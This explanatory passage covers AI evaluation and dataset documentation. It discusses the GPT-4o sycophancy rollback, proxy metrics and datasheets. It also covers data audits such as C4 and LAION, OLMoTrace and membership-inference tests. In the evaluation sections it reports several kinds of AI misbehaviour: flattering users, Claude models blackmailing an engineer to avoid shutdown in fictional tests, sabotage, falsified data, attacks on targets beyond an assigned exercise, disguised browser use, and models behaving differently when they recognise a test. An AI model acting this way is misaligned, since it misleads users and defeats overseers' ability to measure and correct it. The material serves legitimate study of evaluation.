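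OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had given only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. The company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal.

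### The checks before release

Offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Software can compare a mathematical answer with a stored one, but for open-ended replies developers often use a second language model to score each reply against written criteria. That score is a proxy for the reply's quality and may not reflect faults that the criteria leave out. The update's results generally looked good.

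In spot checks, experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether its replies seem helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. The proxy is the impression of a few experts, who can notice problems nobody has listed, but their observations are hard to quantify. Some felt the new model was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had not asked these testers to look for it.

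Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

The last check was a live trial, or A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and how they use the product. A live trial tests the model on real users' questions, but it uses their approval as a proxy for whether the model does what was intended. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

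That result was weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then partly used thumbs-ups to judge whether it had improved. The Society of Actuaries had made a similar mistake when it judged hospital risk scores by how well they predicted cost.

### How approval can rise while help gets worse

Suppose 100 people take part in a trial. Eighty ask questions for which sound advice is also what they want to hear, and the other twenty describe plans that would harm them. The old model gives everyone sound advice. It gets a thumbs-up from 70% of the eighty and 30% of the twenty, for a total of 56 + 6 = 62. The new model answers the eighty equally well but praises the twenty harmful plans, and 80% of those twenty users give it a thumbs-up, for a total of 56 + 16 = 72. Approval rises from 62% to 72%, but the number of people who get sound advice falls from 100 to 80.

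People rate a reply when they read it, usually before they can know whether the advice was good, and they don't go back to change the rating if the advice turns out to be bad. Paid raters have the same difficulty if they lack the time or knowledge to check a reply. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their replies to look preferable to evaluators without improving the replies.

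Some testers felt that the update was "slightly off", though it had done well on every numerical measure. OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since such a vague complaint gives a manager little to act on. But only the testers were free to object to something that nobody had decided to measure.

### Withdrawal and new rules

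OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend. Users complained about the model's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

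OpenAI's tests did not include one for sycophancy, which the Model Spec explicitly discourages. A simple version could work like the invariance tests in CheckList. A tester would ask the same factual question twice, stating opposite opinions as the user, and check whether the facts in the reply change. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the release process.

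OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to that process. It also said that behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch, even if live trials went well and the only evidence against the model was testers' judgement. It planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Letting testers stop a launch may be more valuable than the sycophancy tests, which only guard against a repeat of the same fault, because the next fault may be one that has no test yet. But it depends on managers accepting testers' judgement even when the model has good test results.

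### Training on cases like the test

Once a developer has a test for a fault, it can also train the model on similar cases, which may improve the score without fixing the fault. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on a fault the company had found in its Claude models. In fictional scenarios, models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

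They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which an AI system behaved well. In some sets the AI system also reasoned about its values. Another set contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and asked for advice, instead of these dilemmas.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
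| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two sets look equally good on the test alone. The researchers also ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in other ways.

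A score of 1% can therefore mean that the model has changed generally or that it has learned how to act in one type of story. To tell which, a reader needs to know whether the developer trained the model on anything like the test, just as a reader of SWE-bench scores needs to know whether a model was trained on the answers. Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of the audit in this comparison, and they acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations the audits do not cover.

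Their work also shows that a grader can be misleading. Choosing training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score replies in training gave worse results than choosing them with a language model told simply to reject examples of misbehaviour. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging proper conduct in these situations.

### Models that recognise a test

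All these checks rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Language models increasingly recognise tests, and some write that they are being tested in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

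Let *a* be the share of test cases that a model recognises, *p*_T its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and *p*_R its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The test then measures:

*a* × *p*_T + (1 − *a*) × *p*_R

If a model recognises 95% of test cases as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2% of all other cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1%. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate could be 2%, twenty times as high.

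In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it did not trust the results to represent real situations because the model, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, had often voiced its awareness of the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, these two are the only released models that Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas. That training may have taught them to recognise this kind of scenario, though newer models without it also recognise tests.

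In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but that it voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The improvement is therefore harder to interpret, because a model that suspects it is being tested may flatter users less than it would in ordinary use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic reported that year of Claude Mythos 5.

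Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema argues that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the models' choices, so readers do not know how far, or in which direction, to adjust the audit's results.

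OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days to test the model.

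Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated security exercises, and that it often considered whether the exercise was simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, the exercise overstates the danger.

### Replaying real conversations

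Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. Software removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and the new model writes a replacement. Language models then label the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the frequency of misbehaviour serves as a forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI uses the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

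OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. When it asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of ordinary test cases as tests.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared replay's forecasts with forecasts from difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before. In 13 comparisons where the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Replay's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted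 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real product.

Overall, replay predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as assuming that its rates would match its predecessor's, and was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It did better when the rate had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Replay was closer in 8 of those 11 cases.

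Replay would have given OpenAI realistic conversations to test on in April 2025, but detecting the flattery would still have required telling a grader to look for it or finding it through an open-ended audit. The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user and a flattering model influence each other over weeks. It is unlikely to find a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. People may also ask a more capable model for different things than they did in the old conversations.

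Newer models may also be better at recognising a replay. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another language model to imitate the responses of software tools. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. The gap was about as large when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had voiced awareness, so voiced awareness does not seem to explain the gap, though unvoiced awareness could.

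Outsiders cannot replay recent ChatGPT conversations, because only OpenAI has them. Williams and colleagues instead tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, from 1.75 with OpenAI's data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

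## Datasheets for datasets, and what developers fill in

Several of the faults described so far would have been easier to find if the people who built the datasets had recorded where the data came from. In 2018, machine learning had no standard way of doing this. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The final version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021.

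An engineer who buys a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, gets a datasheet with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors depart slightly from the equations that all capacitors follow in theory, and which departures matter depends on the circuit. Gebru and colleagues argue that datasets are similar, because a flaw that is harmless in one system can do serious damage in another.

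The analogy with electronic components is weaker when it comes to checking a datasheet's claims, because the user of a dataset cannot measure whether the people in it consented. A buyer can measure a capacitor and compare the result with its datasheet, and international standards specify how manufacturers should make and test such parts.

### The questions

The template has about 50 questions in seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset.

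| Group | What a typical question covers | Whom the answers mainly help |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made and funded the dataset, and for what task | Creators, who have to spell out their reasons, and readers looking for conflicts of interest |
| Composition | What each item is, and whether the items represent some larger set | Users deciding whether the data suit their task |
| Collection | How, when and from whom the creators got the data, and with what consent | Users, and the people whose data it is |
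| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data | Users whose task may need what is gone |
| Uses | Tasks for which nobody should use the data | Creators, who have to think about misuse, and users |
| Distribution | Licences, fees and export controls | Users and their lawyers |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how users hear about it | Users who rely on the data for years |

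Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the process, because creators would not have to reflect on the questions if software answered them.

The researchers tested drafts of the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a yes or no answer. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual questions whose answers would help a reader judge compliance.

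Other formats cover similar ground:

- Data statements are for language data. They record who produced and labelled the text, including details such as the annotators' native language.
- Dataset nutrition labels are a shorter summary, modelled on the labels on food.
- Data cards, which came from Google, are a lightweight kind of datasheet.
- Model cards describe a trained model instead of its data. They cover its intended use, its limitations, and how well it did in which tests.
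- Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format. It describes a dataset's files and structure in a standard way, so that software can find and load the data.

### A datasheet for a set of X-rays

Suppose a team builds a dataset for detecting COVID-19, with sick patients from hospital A and healthy ones from hospital B. Many of the failed X-ray classifiers used datasets built roughly this way. The table shows two truthful ways to answer some of the composition and collection questions.

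| Question | Answer for the dataset as a whole | Answer broken down by label |
|---|---|---|
| How many items are there? | 10,000 X-rays, one per patient | 1,000 positive, 9,000 negative |
| Is it a sample of a larger set? | Yes, of the archives of two hospitals | Positive: every case at A. Negative: a random sample from B |
| How did the team acquire the images? | From the archives of two hospitals | Positive: hospital A. Negative: hospital B |
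| Over what period? | 2016 to 2020 | Positive: spring 2020. Negative: 2016 to 2018 |
| With what equipment? | Portable and fixed X-ray machines | Positive: portable. Negative: fixed |
| Are there recommended splits? | 80% for training and 20% for testing, at random | The same for both labels |

The answers in the middle column are accurate, and few users would object to them. In the right-hand column, the answer on how the team acquired the images reveals the shortcut, because the hospital an image came from predicts its label. The answers on period and equipment also point to shortcuts. A held-out test would miss all three if the data were split at random.

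None of the composition or collection questions covers whether the source differs between labels. One question in the "uses" group covers anything about the collection that might affect later use, but it helps only if the team already suspects a problem. A template for labelled data could avoid this by requiring every answer about collection to be broken down by label. A team that had to fill in the right-hand column before collecting data might have decided to include both sick and healthy patients from each hospital.

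### What companies and model cards disclose

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models and datasets, usually with a card. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from the site in *What's documented in AI?*. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied in how informative they were. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaGAI* that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

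The later *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a much smaller sample of 100 cards and found better coverage of evaluation but gaps elsewhere. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 60% covered uses outside the model's intended scope, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how to explain the model's outputs.

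*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, which are large models that serve many purposes, such as the one behind a chatbot. It used 100 yes-or-no criteria, and the average score was 40.69. Of these criteria, 34 concern how a company built its model, including the data and computing power, and the average score on these was 9.2. IBM met all 34, Midjourney and Mistral met none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most three each. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data.

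The average total had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not comparable because only nine criteria stayed the same. Wan and colleagues made several criteria stricter. Previously, for example, companies had earned a point for describing a model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

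The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers gathered public information themselves for six companies that submitted nothing. But some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

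The four companies that sell mainly to businesses met about five times as many of the 34 criteria, on average, as the other nine. Business customers may be better able to demand such information than users of free chatbots, though the index does not test this explanation.

### Disclosure from one release to the next

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined whether each new model comes with as much information as the last, which a company's score does not show. They scored 41 releases from 17 families of language models, such as Meta's Llama, on 24 criteria from the index, applied only to pretraining. ChatGPT searched the developers' technical reports and related documents for evidence and proposed a score of 0 or 1 on each criterion. One researcher then checked every score against the documents, and the other checked them again.

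The average score was 8.90 out of 24. For 27 releases, developers had published the model's weights (its trained parameters) but little else, and these releases averaged 5.19. The other 14 releases were fully open, with training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce the data. They averaged 16.07. The gap is partly due to the definitions, since some of the points are for publishing code and data. The table shows how many releases met each of several criteria.

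| Criterion | Weights only (27) | Fully open (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of acquiring the data | 5 | 14 |
| Methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject area or type of source | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 |
| Train–test overlap | 0 | 0 |

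Developers who release only the weights usually state how much data they used, but rarely where they got it or what it contains. Fully open releases are rare among well-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, and none includes the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

The zeros in the last two rows need explanation. The zero for fully open releases doesn't mean that outsiders lack access, since a developer who publishes its data has little reason to name a particular outsider who can see them. The overlap criterion requires a figure for every capability test that the developer reports. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 scores zero because it gives overlap results only for key benchmarks. It does explain the search method, which used sequences of eight tokens. Some developers met the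 looser standard that Zhang, Klyman and colleagues used in 2024.

Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the next one in its family, which gave 24 comparisons. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all 24, developers lost 38 points on individual criteria and gained 28.

Meta's report on the first Llama named seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from Wikipedia. The Llama 2 report described only a new mix of publicly available sources. The Llama 3.1 report gave shares for broad categories, such as general knowledge and code, and explained much better how Meta had processed the data. The total fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, although the Llama 3.1 report still didn't list the sources. The total can also stay the same when the disclosures change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two fully open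 models, both scored 17, although OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others.

A developer could lose a point without withdrawing a document or changing its practice, because Islam and Zaman counted an earlier report only if the developer explicitly stated that it still applied. They recommend that developers state in each new release which earlier descriptions remain valid, which would take little effort.

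The figures also do not establish a general decline. Two comparisons, Llama 1 with Llama 2 and the first Falcon models with Falcon 2, account for 13 of the lost points and three of the gained points, and therefore for the entire net loss of ten. In the other 22 comparisons, gains and losses were equal, at 25 points each. Older releases have also had longer to accumulate documentation. The sample favours well-documented models, because nearly all of them had to have a technical report. The second researcher saw the first one's decisions, so the two checks were not independent. The study gives stronger support to the finding that a reader cannot assume that what a developer disclosed about one model holds for the next.

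### Does documentation change what people do?

There is little direct evidence. Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments, adding detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The new cards were moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads, which suggests that users notice documentation. But a datasheet is supposed to help people choose suitable data and avoid misuse, and more downloads could mean more misuse.

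For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models to build software. Among the users, 37.5% called documentation critical when choosing a model, slightly fewer than the 40.3% who called the model's size critical. When documentation was incomplete, users compared several websites, tested the model themselves or relied on signals from other users. Only about 5% of invited users took part, and they may care more about documentation than most. Their answers may also differ from what they do in practice.

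There is better evidence that outside pressure gets companies to disclose more. When the transparency index first asked companies for reports in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 criteria each, and some disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Many of these companies stopped cooperating a year later, so the effect may depend on their goodwill. Companies that publish more about their data also haven't necessarily collected better data.

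### Costs and unverified claims

Developers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues blamed time pressure and technical complexity for gaps in their documentation. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time but argue that they save creators from answering the same questions repeatedly. This argument is more convincing for a dataset with many users than for one that a company keeps to itself. For data copied from the web, creators may be unable to answer some questions however much time they spend, because they have no way to ask the people involved about their background or consent.

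Language models could do some of the writing by collecting what developers have already written in several places, though they can't supply information that developers never recorded. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well such models write model and data cards from research papers. Models that summarise long documents often invent details, and the tests showed a trade-off between filling in more fields and staying faithful to the source. Drafts from three models agreed closely on fields such as ethical considerations, but mostly because the sources contained little about them.

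A more serious objection is that nobody checks the answers. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They also warn that it may expose its creators to legal risks, which gives a company a reason to leave out the answers that matter most. An unverified answer is still better than a blank one if it is specific, because a former employee or a researcher with access to the data can show that a statement like "we used no patient records" is false.

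### Records made by the training process

An accurate datasheet may not describe the data a model was trained on, because developers filter datasets, combine them and use some parts more often than others. Even a perfect datasheet for Common Crawl would not show which of its pages Meta kept for Llama. A datasheet may also go out of date if someone changes the data without updating it.

One remedy is to have the software that processes the data keep the record. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for models that work with clinical notes. It gives every version of the data, code and model a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different string. At each step, from extracting the notes to training and testing the model, the software logs details such as the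 settings and the hash of the result. A reader can then trace the released model back to the training run and the exact version of the data. A datasheet and a model card accompany the log and refer to the same versions.

For the X-ray dataset, such a log could include the hospital and label of every image. Software could then compare the two before each training run and warn the team that they match perfectly, even if nobody had thought to check. A log would also help with the problem Islam and Zaman found. If two releases list the same hash for their training data, the earlier description still applies. If the hashes differ, the data have changed, though the hashes alone don't show how.

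Imanov and colleagues also want developers to measure how many test notes have a near-copy in the training data, and to report the result at every level of similarity so that they can't pick the one threshold that makes the overlap look small. If the documentation for a new version is less complete than before, their system should block the release until someone restores what is missing.

They demonstrated the format on 498,000 synthetic notes, which shows that a team can fill it in but not that it prevents mistakes in a hospital. People still have to enter some of the facts, such as whether patients consented, and a hash protects an entry from later changes whether or not it is true. The log covers only the data that passed through the logged software, so a developer who trained the model further on other files could leave that step out. Outsiders who receive the hashes without the data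 cannot recompute them, so they have to trust that the hashes belong to the files the developer describes.

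## Finding out what a model was trained on, with and without the data

A developer's account of its training data may be wrong or incomplete, and the developer may not know it. Anyone who has the data can check the account against it. Researchers who searched large public collections found material that the collections' descriptions had not mentioned, and one collection was withdrawn as a result. Most developers keep their data private, so outsiders can examine only the model, which is a much less effective way to check.

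### Audits of public collections

C4 is a collection of English web text that Google used to train several language models. Its makers filtered Common Crawl's April 2019 copy of the web, which left 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. They described the filters and released scripts to rebuild the collection, but running those scripts cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a copy that anyone could download and examined its contents.

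Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from countries that require applications in a language other than English, so much of their text was probably machine-translated. Some older patents had been digitized with scanning software, which misspells some words and omits others. US military websites contributed 34 million tokens.

C4 also contained test material. Dodge and colleagues searched for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In tests of summarising and similar writing tasks, between 1.9% and 24.9% of the reference answers were in C4, so a model could have learned to copy them. In a reading test built from Wikipedia, 53.6% of the sentences were in C4 but only 1.8% of the questions were, which is less serious because the model has seen the passage but not the question about it.

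The most troubling finding concerned text that had been filtered out. One filter discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. According to software that guesses a text's dialect, this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets and must misclassify many web pages, but the gap is large. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents were mainly sexual, and the rest included pages on medicine, science and law. The filter removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

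Full access to C4 would not have revealed this, because the removed pages are not in it. Dodge and colleagues had to compare C4 with a version made without the word filter.

An audit of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions, had greater consequences. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. Viewing such images is illegal for most researchers, so he relied largely on software that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

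LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched records held by child protection organisations. Neither step affected copies people had already downloaded or models they had trained on them.

A random sample of 100,000 entries would most likely have contained none of the 3,226 suspected ones, because the full list had more than five billion. To find them, Thiel needed the whole list and a specific idea of what to look for.

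### Tracing a model's output to its training text

When the training data is public, a user can also search it for the source of something the model wrote. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo model's reply that appear word for word in that data and shows the documents containing them.

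The data for the largest of these models comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to read through for every reply. Ai2 therefore sorts them in advance into a suffix array, a list of every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the list is:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
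6. the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept". This belongs alphabetically between entries 5 and 6, so the longest match must be at the start of one of them. Entry 5 shares two words with it and entry 6 shares one, so the longest match is "the cat". A computer finds this place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

OLMoTrace runs this search from every position in the reply and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens in the reply. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the match, so long passages with rare words get the lowest products and rank first. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation. In a trial on 98 conversations, the search took 4.5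 seconds on average.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of the output. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, and its calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in the training data. Any model that could apply the formula would write the same line, whether or not it had been trained on that document. A common phrase may also occur in thousands of documents, and the tool shows only ten of them, chosen at random.

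The documents a model learned something from may share no wording with the model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens after someone renamed the variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces, which many other programs also contain.

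Showing that a document caused an output would require retraining the model without the document and checking whether the output changed. Some methods try to estimate this effect with less computation. *TRAK* (2023) tests its method on facts that a language model got right only after fine-tuning, which makes it possible to check whether the method identifies the documents responsible. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, the classical method of this kind, too computationally intensive for trillions of tokens.

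### How a membership test works

Outsiders can't examine training data that a developer keeps private, but they can try a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in that data.

Training makes a model assign higher probabilities to the texts it learns from, so the simplest test measures how well the model predicts a text. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, the score is the average log-likelihood:

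*S*(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The test classifies the text as a member if *S*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*.

This score depends heavily on how predictable the text is for any model. A tester can correct for that by subtracting the score from a reference model that did not train on the text. In this invented example, a higher (less negative) score means a better prediction:

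| Text | Model under test | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous nursery rhyme | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| An obscure blog post | −2.7 | −3.0 | 0.3 |

The model predicts the rhyme far better than it predicts the blog post, but so does the reference model, because the rhyme is all over the web. The model predicts the blog post better than the reference model does, which is stronger evidence that the model was trained on it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes other corrections, such as dividing by the text's compressed size or averaging over only the least likely tokens.

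A test's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that score above the threshold, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that do.

A low false-positive rate is not enough if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an authors' society tests 10,000 books, of which the developer used 100. The test has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 50 of the 100 used books and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 50 of the 545 flagged books, or 9%, were in the training data. If *π* is the share of candidates that are members, the share of flagged texts that really are members is:

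*π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR)

If the developer had used half of the books, the same test would be right about 91% of those it flagged.

### Test sets with a date shortcut

Early results looked promising. Researchers often tested their methods on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages about events. Its members came from pages written before 2017, which most language models had probably been trained on. Its non-members came from pages written after the start of 2023, too late to be in the tested models' training data. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published test identified 43.2% of the members.

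In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two groups without using a language model. One rule classified a passage as a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later, and it caught 52.3% of members at the same false-positive rate. A simple classifier based only on which words a passage contained caught 94.7%. The date was a shortcut, like the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays, so high scores on WikiMIA were not evidence that a test could detect training data.

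Blind classifiers like these beat the best published results on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined. One set was designed to avoid the problem by comparing scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March. Even there, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" (a model released that month) or a file name linked to a conference deadline. *FiMMIA* (2025) still found severe differences of this kind in most of the newer test sets it checked.

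Duan and colleagues removed the shortcut by taking members and non-members from the same sources. They used models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data were public, and measured performance by the AUC, which here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing would give 0.5, and none of the five tests reached 0.6 in any subject area except computer code.

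They give two main reasons. The models had seen each text only about once among a huge number of others, so any one text left little trace. Texts outside the training data also shared much of their wording with texts in it, which made the two hard to tell apart. In the average Wikipedia passage outside the training data, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in that data.

### Stronger tests on large models

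These results left open whether better tests would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known tests, which usually takes too much compute to use on language models. It trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that any given text is in the training data of some models but not others. The tester then measures how well the model under test predicts the text and checks which group's results are closer.

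The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each test. Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters but 0.553 for the largest. Repeating texts during training made them easier to detect. When a small model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

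Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on a real model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training, replacing some of the original text with new documents. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, a coin flip decided which one to add. Ai2's own model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from these replacements, so it showed how the model would have turned out without the added documents.

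Among documents that the model had not seen before, one exposure was enough to make the added document's likelihood rise more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. How much of this effect a tester can detect depends on which reference model is available.

| Reference model | Who could have it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.566 at best |
| The model from before this training stage | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | 0.603 |
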